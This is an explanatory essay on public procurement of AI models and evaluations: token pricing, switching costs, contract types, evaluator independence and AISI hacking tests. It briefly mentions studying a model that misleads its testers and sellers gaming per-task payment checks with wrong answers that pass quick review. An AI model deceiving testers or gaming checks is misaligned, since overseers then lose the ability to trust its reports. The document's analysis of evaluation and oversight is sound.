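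Losing a supplier in a dispute over permitted uses affects a buyer much as a mid-job price dispute does. Staff have to rebuild their tools on another model, and the department has to pay for both the old work and the new. The two sides can reduce that risk by agreeing before work starts on which uses the contract forbids, who decides unclear cases, and how much notice either side must give before ending access.

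### What happened to the $1 subscriptions

Civilian agencies got their first frontier models for almost nothing. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA 2025). Anthropic matched the price six days later and extended its offer to all three branches of government (GSA 2025). In September, xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42 per organisation, for a longer period than any earlier offer (GSA 2025).

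A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the usual price had been $191 per user per year (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). An agency with 1,000 users therefore saved $190,999.

The offers were temporary, and those from Anthropic and Google were due to expire at the end of September 2026 (Robles, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replaced its flat fee with a charge per token, the small piece of text by which AI companies measure use. Agencies get a 50% discount on that charge, with no minimum order (GSA). The deal runs for 27 months from October 1, 2026 (MeriTalk), and each agency funds its own order (OpenAI). It also covers state, local and tribal governments (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). GSA's Laura Stanton presented the change as the next logical step now that agencies were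 making AI part of their regular operations.

OpenAI also waived a licence fee that it says is normally $15 per user per month, or $180 a year. That is nearly as much as the $191 a year the whole subscription used to cost. Agencies now pay for usage, and at half price they will spend the same as before on a user who consumes $382 of tokens a year at list prices, or about $32 a month. An office worker who asks a few questions a day might use much less. A programmer who leaves an AI agent running on long tasks could use far more.

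The new terms move the risk of heavy use from OpenAI to the agencies. An agency can limit this risk by setting a monthly cap for each team and checking early bills against its budget. It should also find out whether the agreement fixes the list prices. A 50% discount gives little protection if the seller can raise those prices, or if staff move to a newer model that uses more tokens and costs more per token.

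### How a low entry price affects the next negotiation

After a year of nearly free use, an agency's staff know the product and have built tools around it. For example, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT lets employees create custom assistants for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. Moving those tools to another company's model costs money, so the current supplier can charge more than its rivals, by up to the cost of moving, without giving the agency a financial reason to leave.

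Suppose an agency's 1,000 users could move to a rival model for $120,000 a year, but retraining staff and rebuilding their tools would cost $150,000 once. Over a 27-month agreement, the switching cost comes to about $67,000 a year:

highest price before switching pays = 120,000 + 150,000 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 187,000

So the current supplier could charge about $187,000 a year, 56% more than the rival, and keep the customer.

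The agency could still save money overall, because it would overpay by $150,000 across the 27 months but saved almost $191,000 in the first year. The $1 offer was a good deal if the agency would otherwise have paid full price. If it would not have bought the product at all, it saved nothing and now depends on a product it has to pay for. The result also changes if the switching cost keeps growing, as it probably will when an agency connects a model to its records and payment systems.

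Competition can reduce the problem in two ways. A rival may pay some of the cost of moving to win the customer, much as all these companies did with their first offers. An agency can also use several models from the start. With the 2025 offers, it could have tried ChatGPT, Claude and Grok for a total of $2.42. The Pentagon follows a similar policy on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, which began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Officials say they want to avoid "vendor lock". With a second supplier, staff must learn two products, but the agency can credibly threaten to leave.

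An agency can also lower its switching costs before the cheap period ends. It can keep its instructions, test questions and reference files in formats that work with any model, and rerun a sample of its work on a rival's model every few months. A supplier that knows the agency could move in two weeks is less able to raise its price.

### Judging a price without seeing the costs

A $1 subscription is not evidence of a fair price for a later contract, and neither is a fixed payment that a company accepted to win initial business. Agencies buying commercial services usually have no right to see the seller's accounts, but they can test a quotation in other ways.

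#### Published usage prices

List prices show how much of a quotation is for running the model. Suppose an agency wants a system that summarises 100,000 documents a year, and a supplier quotes $500,000 to build it and run it for the first year. Each document has 10,000 tokens and each summary 1,000. At invented prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written:

reading = 1,000 million tokens × $5 per million = $5,000

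writing = 100 million tokens × $25 per million = $2,500

The model would cost $7,500 at list price, or $3,750 with a 50% discount. Running each document through it ten times would still cost little compared with the $500,000 quotation. Nearly all of the quotation must be for engineers, security, support and profit.

At $250 an hour, $492,500 would buy 1,970 hours, or roughly a year of one engineer's work. When negotiating, the contracting officer can ask whether the job needs that much work and compare the answer with bids from firms that build similar systems on the same model.

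#### Competition

Competing bids are more useful when the agency compares test results as well as prices. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that having several models lets users compare their answers, accuracy and speed. Warren asked the Pentagon what testing of this kind it does. An agency can give each bidder's system the same 200 sample tasks, none of which the bidders have seen, and compare the results with the bids.

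Competition works less well when all the bidders are willing to lose money. xAI offered its service for 42 cents, 58 cents less than its rivals. We can infer from these prices that the companies wanted federal customers, but we can't infer what the service costs. The agency should therefore ask bidders to quote prices for later years as well as the first, and judge them on the total.

#### Paying for completed tasks

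A low price per attempt can hide a high failure rate. If an agency repeats a failed task until it succeeds, and pays someone to check every attempt, the average cost is

cost per completed task = (price per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

The table uses invented prices for two models, with checking at $2 per attempt.

| | Price per attempt | Success rate | Model cost per completed task | Cost including checks |
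|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $0.40 | 50% | $0.80 | $4.80 |
| Model B | $0.60 | 90% | $0.67 | $2.89 |

Model A costs the agency two-thirds more once staff time spent checking its work is included, although its price is a third lower. Checking costs more than the tokens, so an agency that negotiated only over token charges would leave the larger expense out of the negotiation.

The agency could instead pay only for completed tasks. The seller would then carry the risk of failure, as it does under any fixed price, and would have a reason to improve the success rate. Model A's seller would need at least 80 cents per completed task to earn what it now gets from charging for every attempt. The agency would need to know only what a completed task is worth to it, not the seller's costs.

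This method suits work with a clear right answer, such as matching invoices to orders, but works poorly for research or policy advice, where the two sides could argue over every result. A seller paid this way also gains by choosing easy cases or giving wrong answers that pass a quick check. The agency therefore has to assign the tasks itself, have its own staff examine a random sample of the finished work in depth, and get a refund for errors they find. For a larger custom project, milestone payments can serve the same purpose if the agency controls the test for each milestone.

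## Buying evaluations and safety research

Paying for each finished task works when the buyer can check the answers. An agency that commissions an evaluation often can't, because it is paying to find out something it doesn't know. How much of the work it can specify and check depends on whether it is buying a run of an established test, the design of a new test, or open-ended safety research.

### Running an established test

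The agency can specify nearly everything about an established test: the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the time limit and the report's contents. It can check the work by asking someone else to repeat a few runs. A fixed price per report suits this work, with a separate line item for computing if that cost varies a lot between models.

The cost of running the same evaluation can vary a good deal between models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network that the two OpenAI models broke into in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, about two and a half times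 as much.

The contract should state the number of attempts because a capable model may fail on any one of them. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier, weaker network in 3 of 10 attempts. If that was its true success rate, a laboratory that tried once had a 70% chance of reporting that the model couldn't do it. The chance falls to 34% with three attempts and 3% with ten. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder network in all 12 attempts. A single attempt would have been enough, but nobody could have known that in advance, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

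### Designing a new test

AISI took five months to design, build and secure that network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped. If five engineers had worked on it full time at $220 an hour, the labour would have cost about $880,000, more than 5,000 times the price of a median run.

An agency buying a new test can describe its subject and how the finished test should behave, but it can't list the tasks because it is hiring the contractor to write them. Staged fixed prices suit this work. The agency might pay one price for a design and ten sample tasks, another for the full test, and a third for the first set of results, with the right to stop after each stage. If nobody can estimate the cost of the first stage, the agency can reimburse the contractor's costs for that stage instead.

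Each stage needs a check that the laboratory can't pass just by delivering something. The agency can ask whether human specialists can solve the tasks, whether stronger models score higher than weaker ones, and whether an independent team can find a way around the intended route. On AISI's network, for example, a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

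The laboratory shouldn't have to guarantee that the test will stay difficult. A model solved AISI's network the first time the institute used it. A laboratory that gave this guarantee would bear the risk that progress in AI makes the test easy, and it would either charge the agency a lot for that or make the test needlessly obscure.

### Paying for research by effort

An agency that commissions a study of why a model misleads its testers cannot know in advance what the study will find or how long it will take. It can specify the question, the researchers, their hours and the records they keep. Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* allows a level-of-effort contract for this kind of investigation. The agency pays for the agreed hours whatever the team finds, and usually gets a report.

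A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract can also buy a set amount of effort. In its "term" form, the agency repays the laboratory's costs for the period and pays the fee at the end if it considers the work satisfactory. This form differs from a fixed-rate contract mainly in who bears the risk of rising wages. Suppose three researchers work 1,800 hours each in a year, or 5,400 hours, and each hour costs the laboratory $200. At a fixed rate of $220 an hour, the agency pays $1,188,000 and the laboratory makes a profit of $108,000. If a shortage of researchers raises the laboratory's cost to $220 an hour, it makes no profit. Under the term form with a fee of $75,600, the agency would pay $1,263,600 after the same rise, and the laboratory would still earn its fee.

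Under either version, the agency still doesn't know whether the researchers are pursuing a good idea. The agency can name the researchers in the contract, ask for a monthly record that includes failed experiments, and review the work every three months, with the option to end it. Researchers who know they will be paid for a negative result have less reason to overstate a weak positive one.

Part 16 has two less common contract types that may also help. Under a cost-sharing contract, the agency repays only an agreed part of the costs and pays no fee, which might suit a laboratory that wants to do the research anyway. For small research contracts with a short deadline, the two sides can agree on a ceiling and a provisional price, then settle the final price after the work is done. The head of the contracting activity must approve this, and the estimated cost can't exceed the limit for simplified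 purchases, which rose to $350,000 in October 2025. A four-week study of an unfamiliar model could cost less than that.

### Why a fixed price can buy a shallow test

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AISI network used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that was presumably the same text read again, but it is still far more than anyone could read line by line, so a laboratory has to decide how much of the record its experts will study. The buyer can easily count the runs, but can't easily tell whether a specialist spent ten hours or one working out why the model failed.

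Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their best-known example, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the exam and less on curiosity or clear writing. When the worker's cost depends only on total effort, a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentive should be on every task that competes with it for time. The best contract can be a flat wage even when some tasks can be measured well.

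Unlike a flat wage, a fixed price per report lets the laboratory keep whatever it saves. If its experts cost $300 an hour and it cuts 40 hours of reading, it saves $12,000, and the report may look the same. A level-of-effort contract is closer to a flat wage because the laboratory has to supply the hours and gains nothing by rushing the work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, then give strong incentives only for the measurable job. For an evaluation, this means paying a fixed price for completing the runs and an hourly rate for interpreting them. Ideally, different people would do the two jobs, so that an engineer behind schedule couldn't finish the runs by using time meant for interpretation.

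*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a similar warning based on a different argument. Its main example is private prisons. A contractor can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality in ways the contract doesn't cover, or into improving quality. The contractor can cut costs without the government's approval, as long as it still meets the contract's terms, and it keeps all the savings. To be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes they split the gain equally.

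Suppose a laboratory could spend $20,000 setting up an automatic grader to replace its expert readers. The grader would save the laboratory $50,000 but make the report worth $40,000 less to the agency. The laboratory would go ahead because it would gain $30,000, even though the two sides together would lose $10,000. Now suppose it could spend $30,000 developing an extra check worth $50,000 to the agency after running costs. The two sides together would gain $20,000, but the laboratory wouldn't develop the check because it would expect to receive only half of the $50,000.

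Hart and colleagues concluded that the case for doing the work in-house is stronger when cost-cutting does more harm to quality. In their model, government employees have weaker incentives both to cut costs and to improve the work. This adds to Bajari and Tadelis's case for keeping unpredictable evaluations in-house, since a public testing centre might also retain the judgement about what a result means. An important limit is that the model assumes the two sides can't write a cost-sharing contract. If the agency repaid the laboratory's costs, the laboratory would keep no savings and have much less reason to replace its readers.

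### Testing without a stopping point

Reimbursing costs creates the opposite problem, because the laboratory loses nothing by testing for another week, and its staff may enjoy the work and want to publish it. The agency can find it hard to object, because another test might always reveal something.

Simple statistics can supply a stopping rule for the measurable part. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts, the standard error of the estimated rate (its typical error) is

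√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ number of attempts)

| Attempts | Typical error | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 percentage points | $1,680 |
| 40 | 7 percentage points | $6,720 |
| 160 | 4 percentage points | $26,880 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs. An agency that only needs to know whether a model can do something at all might stop at ten runs, but detecting a modest change between two versions takes many more. The contract can state the precision the agency wants and require the agency's approval for runs beyond those needed to reach it.

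Statistics help much less when experts are looking for unknown ways a model might misbehave. For this work, the agency can release hours in blocks of 40. After each block, the laboratory writes a page explaining what it found and what it would do next, and the agency either approves another block or ends the work.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Even a contract that pays for enough hours won't produce an honest report if the evaluator benefits from a favourable one. The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must send the regulator an audit of their emissions each year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the samples, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them all.

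Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly moved about half the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with an average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
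- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but in repeat readings 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant in compliance.

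The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement probably did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely.

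Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of auditors' particle readings falling just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. The researchers changed several things together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that those payments had an effect of their own. The researchers put the gross cost at around $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They also warned that the colleges might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

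### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

AI developers have a similar power over the people who test their models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. When a government agency pays for the evaluation, the developer no longer controls the funding but usually still controls access to the model, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model still has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

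A central fund seems the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and an agency or an independent body could hire the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva) that evaluation lacks a viable business model.

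Random assignment of evaluators would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all taking the same measurements. Only a few groups test frontier models, and a specialist in biological weapons can't replace one in network security. If only three evaluators were qualified, an agency could rotate them, but a developer could probably guess which one would come next.

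Repeat checks would work for established tests. If the agency ordered 60 runs at $168 each, a second laboratory could repeat a fifth of them for about $2,000, plus staff time. The second laboratory would need access to exactly the same version of the model, and the agency would have to allow for chance, because two honest laboratories could easily get 3 and 6 successes in ten runs. In open-ended research, a second team might look elsewhere and find something different without either team being wrong, so paying evaluators to agree with each other would only encourage conventional work.

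The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI, because Gujarat's regulator could and did cut off factories' electricity. American developers submit to pre-release tests voluntarily, and an accurate report may change nothing if nobody can act on it.

### Evaluators' ties to developers

Evaluators have begun to write rules for their own independence. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories called for evaluators with full editorial control over their findings. They say frontier companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no evaluator should accept payment that depends on its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also treats an evaluator as not independent if it holds equity in the company it is testing.

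METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had used their free model access and computing credits. Credits are less worrying than a fee because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them, but they can still make its work depend on a developer's goodwill.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's longer standard for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and does not address evaluators' hope of being invited back. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces shared funders and staff who moved between evaluators, foundations and AI companies. The dispute is also becoming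 more political. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

These are good reasons for disclosure, but a ban on all past ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, because they learned by building one. An agency could exclude anyone who holds equity in the developer or is negotiating a job there, require disclosure of other ties, and give the repeat checks to a team with different funders.

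### How governments and developers arrange the work now

Governments pay for this work in quite different ways. AISI's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with about £15 million. It offered researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services added computing credits. The institute's earlier grants for research on AI's wider effects on society were for up to £200,000 per project. Grants suit research that can't be specified in advance, though a funder has less say over the work than a buyer would. Anthropic also backed the Alignment Project, so its money helps pay for research that may examine its own models.

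In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office held a competitive tender for technical help worth about €9 million, split into six lots. Five covered kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. Separate lots let specialists bid for the work they know, and keep the office from depending on one supplier for everything.

NIST's testing centre gets access to models through agreements with developers. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covered joint research and access to major models before and after release. NIST announced no payment. The centre buys some of the test design separately, as it did with the $2.1 million order for cybersecurity tasks, which keeps evaluators' pay separate from the access developers provide.

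Developers also make their own arrangements with evaluators, on widely varying terms. CNA reports that Anthropic is creating three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR has the highest level, and six of its staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The lowest level appears to fall short of the editorial control that the forum's signatories want, but Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more.

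### A budget for four weeks

Suppose an agency wants to know within four weeks whether a new model can break into three existing simulated networks. It asks for 20 attempts on each, 60 in all. The hourly rates below are invented, and the computing estimate assumes that an attempt on each network costs as much as one on AISI's.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median, 60 runs would cost 60 × $168 = $10,080 in tokens and take 924 hours. At GPT-6 Astra's median, they would cost 60 × $429 = $25,740 and take 2,556 hours. Renting the machines for each copy of a network at $5 an hour would add $4,620 or $12,780, bringing the computing cost to about $14,700 for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and $38,520 for one like GPT-6 Astra. These totals are rough because they are based on medians, and a few very long runs could raise the bill.

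| Line | Pricing | Expected cost | Most the agency pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers to set up, run and report: 480 hours at $220 | One fixed price, due on delivery | $105,600 | $105,600 |
| Outside experts to study the results: 120 hours at $350 | Hourly rate, up to 160 hours | $42,000 | $56,000 |
| Computing for 60 runs | Repaid at cost, with no mark-up | $14,700 | $40,000 |
| Total | | $162,300 | $201,600 |

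Each line assigns a risk to the side that can handle it better. The laboratory knows how long its engineers take to run a test, so it can bear the risk of a fixed price for that work. Neither side knows how much there will be to explain, so the agency buys expert hours as it needs them. The computing bill depends on the model, which the laboratory can't control, and the laboratory earns nothing from extra runs because there is no mark-up. If the agency insisted on one price for the whole job, a careful laboratory would quote close to $201,600, and the agency would probably overpay by almost $40,000. An American agency could put the fixed price and the other two lines in one contract, but it would have to justify the time-and-materials part.

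Time may limit the computing more than money does. If set-up takes the first week and the report takes the last, the runs have to fit into the 336 hours between. The laboratory would need three copies of the networks running at once if the model were as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra, but about nine if it were as slow as GPT-6 Astra. The contract should require the laboratory to reserve enough capacity for the slower case.

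Free credits from the developer would save about $10,000 here, or 6% of the expected cost. That saving seems too small to justify letting the company under test supply part of the budget. Credits would be worth much more to a research team that trains its own models.

This budget leaves out building the networks, which could cost several times as much as the whole evaluation. It would also be too small if the model solved all three networks on the first day, as happened to AISI, because the agency would then want harder tests that didn't exist yet.

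### Clauses that protect the result

The access clause should name the model version and say whether its safeguards are on, how fast the laboratory may query it and which records the laboratory can see. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a laboratory with only the public version might have reported much weaker hacking ability. The clause should also say who pays for delays and whether they move the deadline. If the developer withdraws the model for a week, three engineers still cost the laboratory's client $5,280 a day at the rate above.

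Access to a developer's staff can matter as much as access to its model. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews. An agency can't require a developer to allow these interviews through its contract with a laboratory, so it would have to include the requirement in its own agreement with the developer.

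METR's terms with Anthropic are a useful model for publication rights. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's own practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. An agency could add a deadline for the developer to request redactions, such as 14 days, after which the laboratory may publish. Some findings about weapons or unpatched software will have to stay secret, and the contract should specify who decides which ones.

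An agency should pay the fixed price when the laboratory delivers a report that meets the specification, whatever the report concludes. This rules out a bonus for a clean result. It also rules out a bounty for each danger found, which would reward exaggeration. The Gujarat payments avoided both problems by rewarding readings that matched a repeat reading, and the agency could pay for the 60 runs in the same way.

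Models change after a test, so the agency should agree a price for repeating it. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's earlier network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance, but a buyer with only the older result would have wanted to repeat the test. In the example, a repeat might need 160 engineer-hours, or $35,200, plus computing at cost. If the contract lets the agency order the repeat at that price for a year, the laboratory can't raise the price during that time, even if it is the only supplier that knows the test.

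A limit on added work protects both sides. If the developer sends a new version in week three, or an official asks for another kind of risk to be tested, the laboratory should start the extra work only after the contracting officer signs a change stating the added price, the new deadline and anything the agency will drop to make room. The contract could cap the total of such additions at a quarter of the original price, here about $40,000, and treat anything beyond that as a new purchase.
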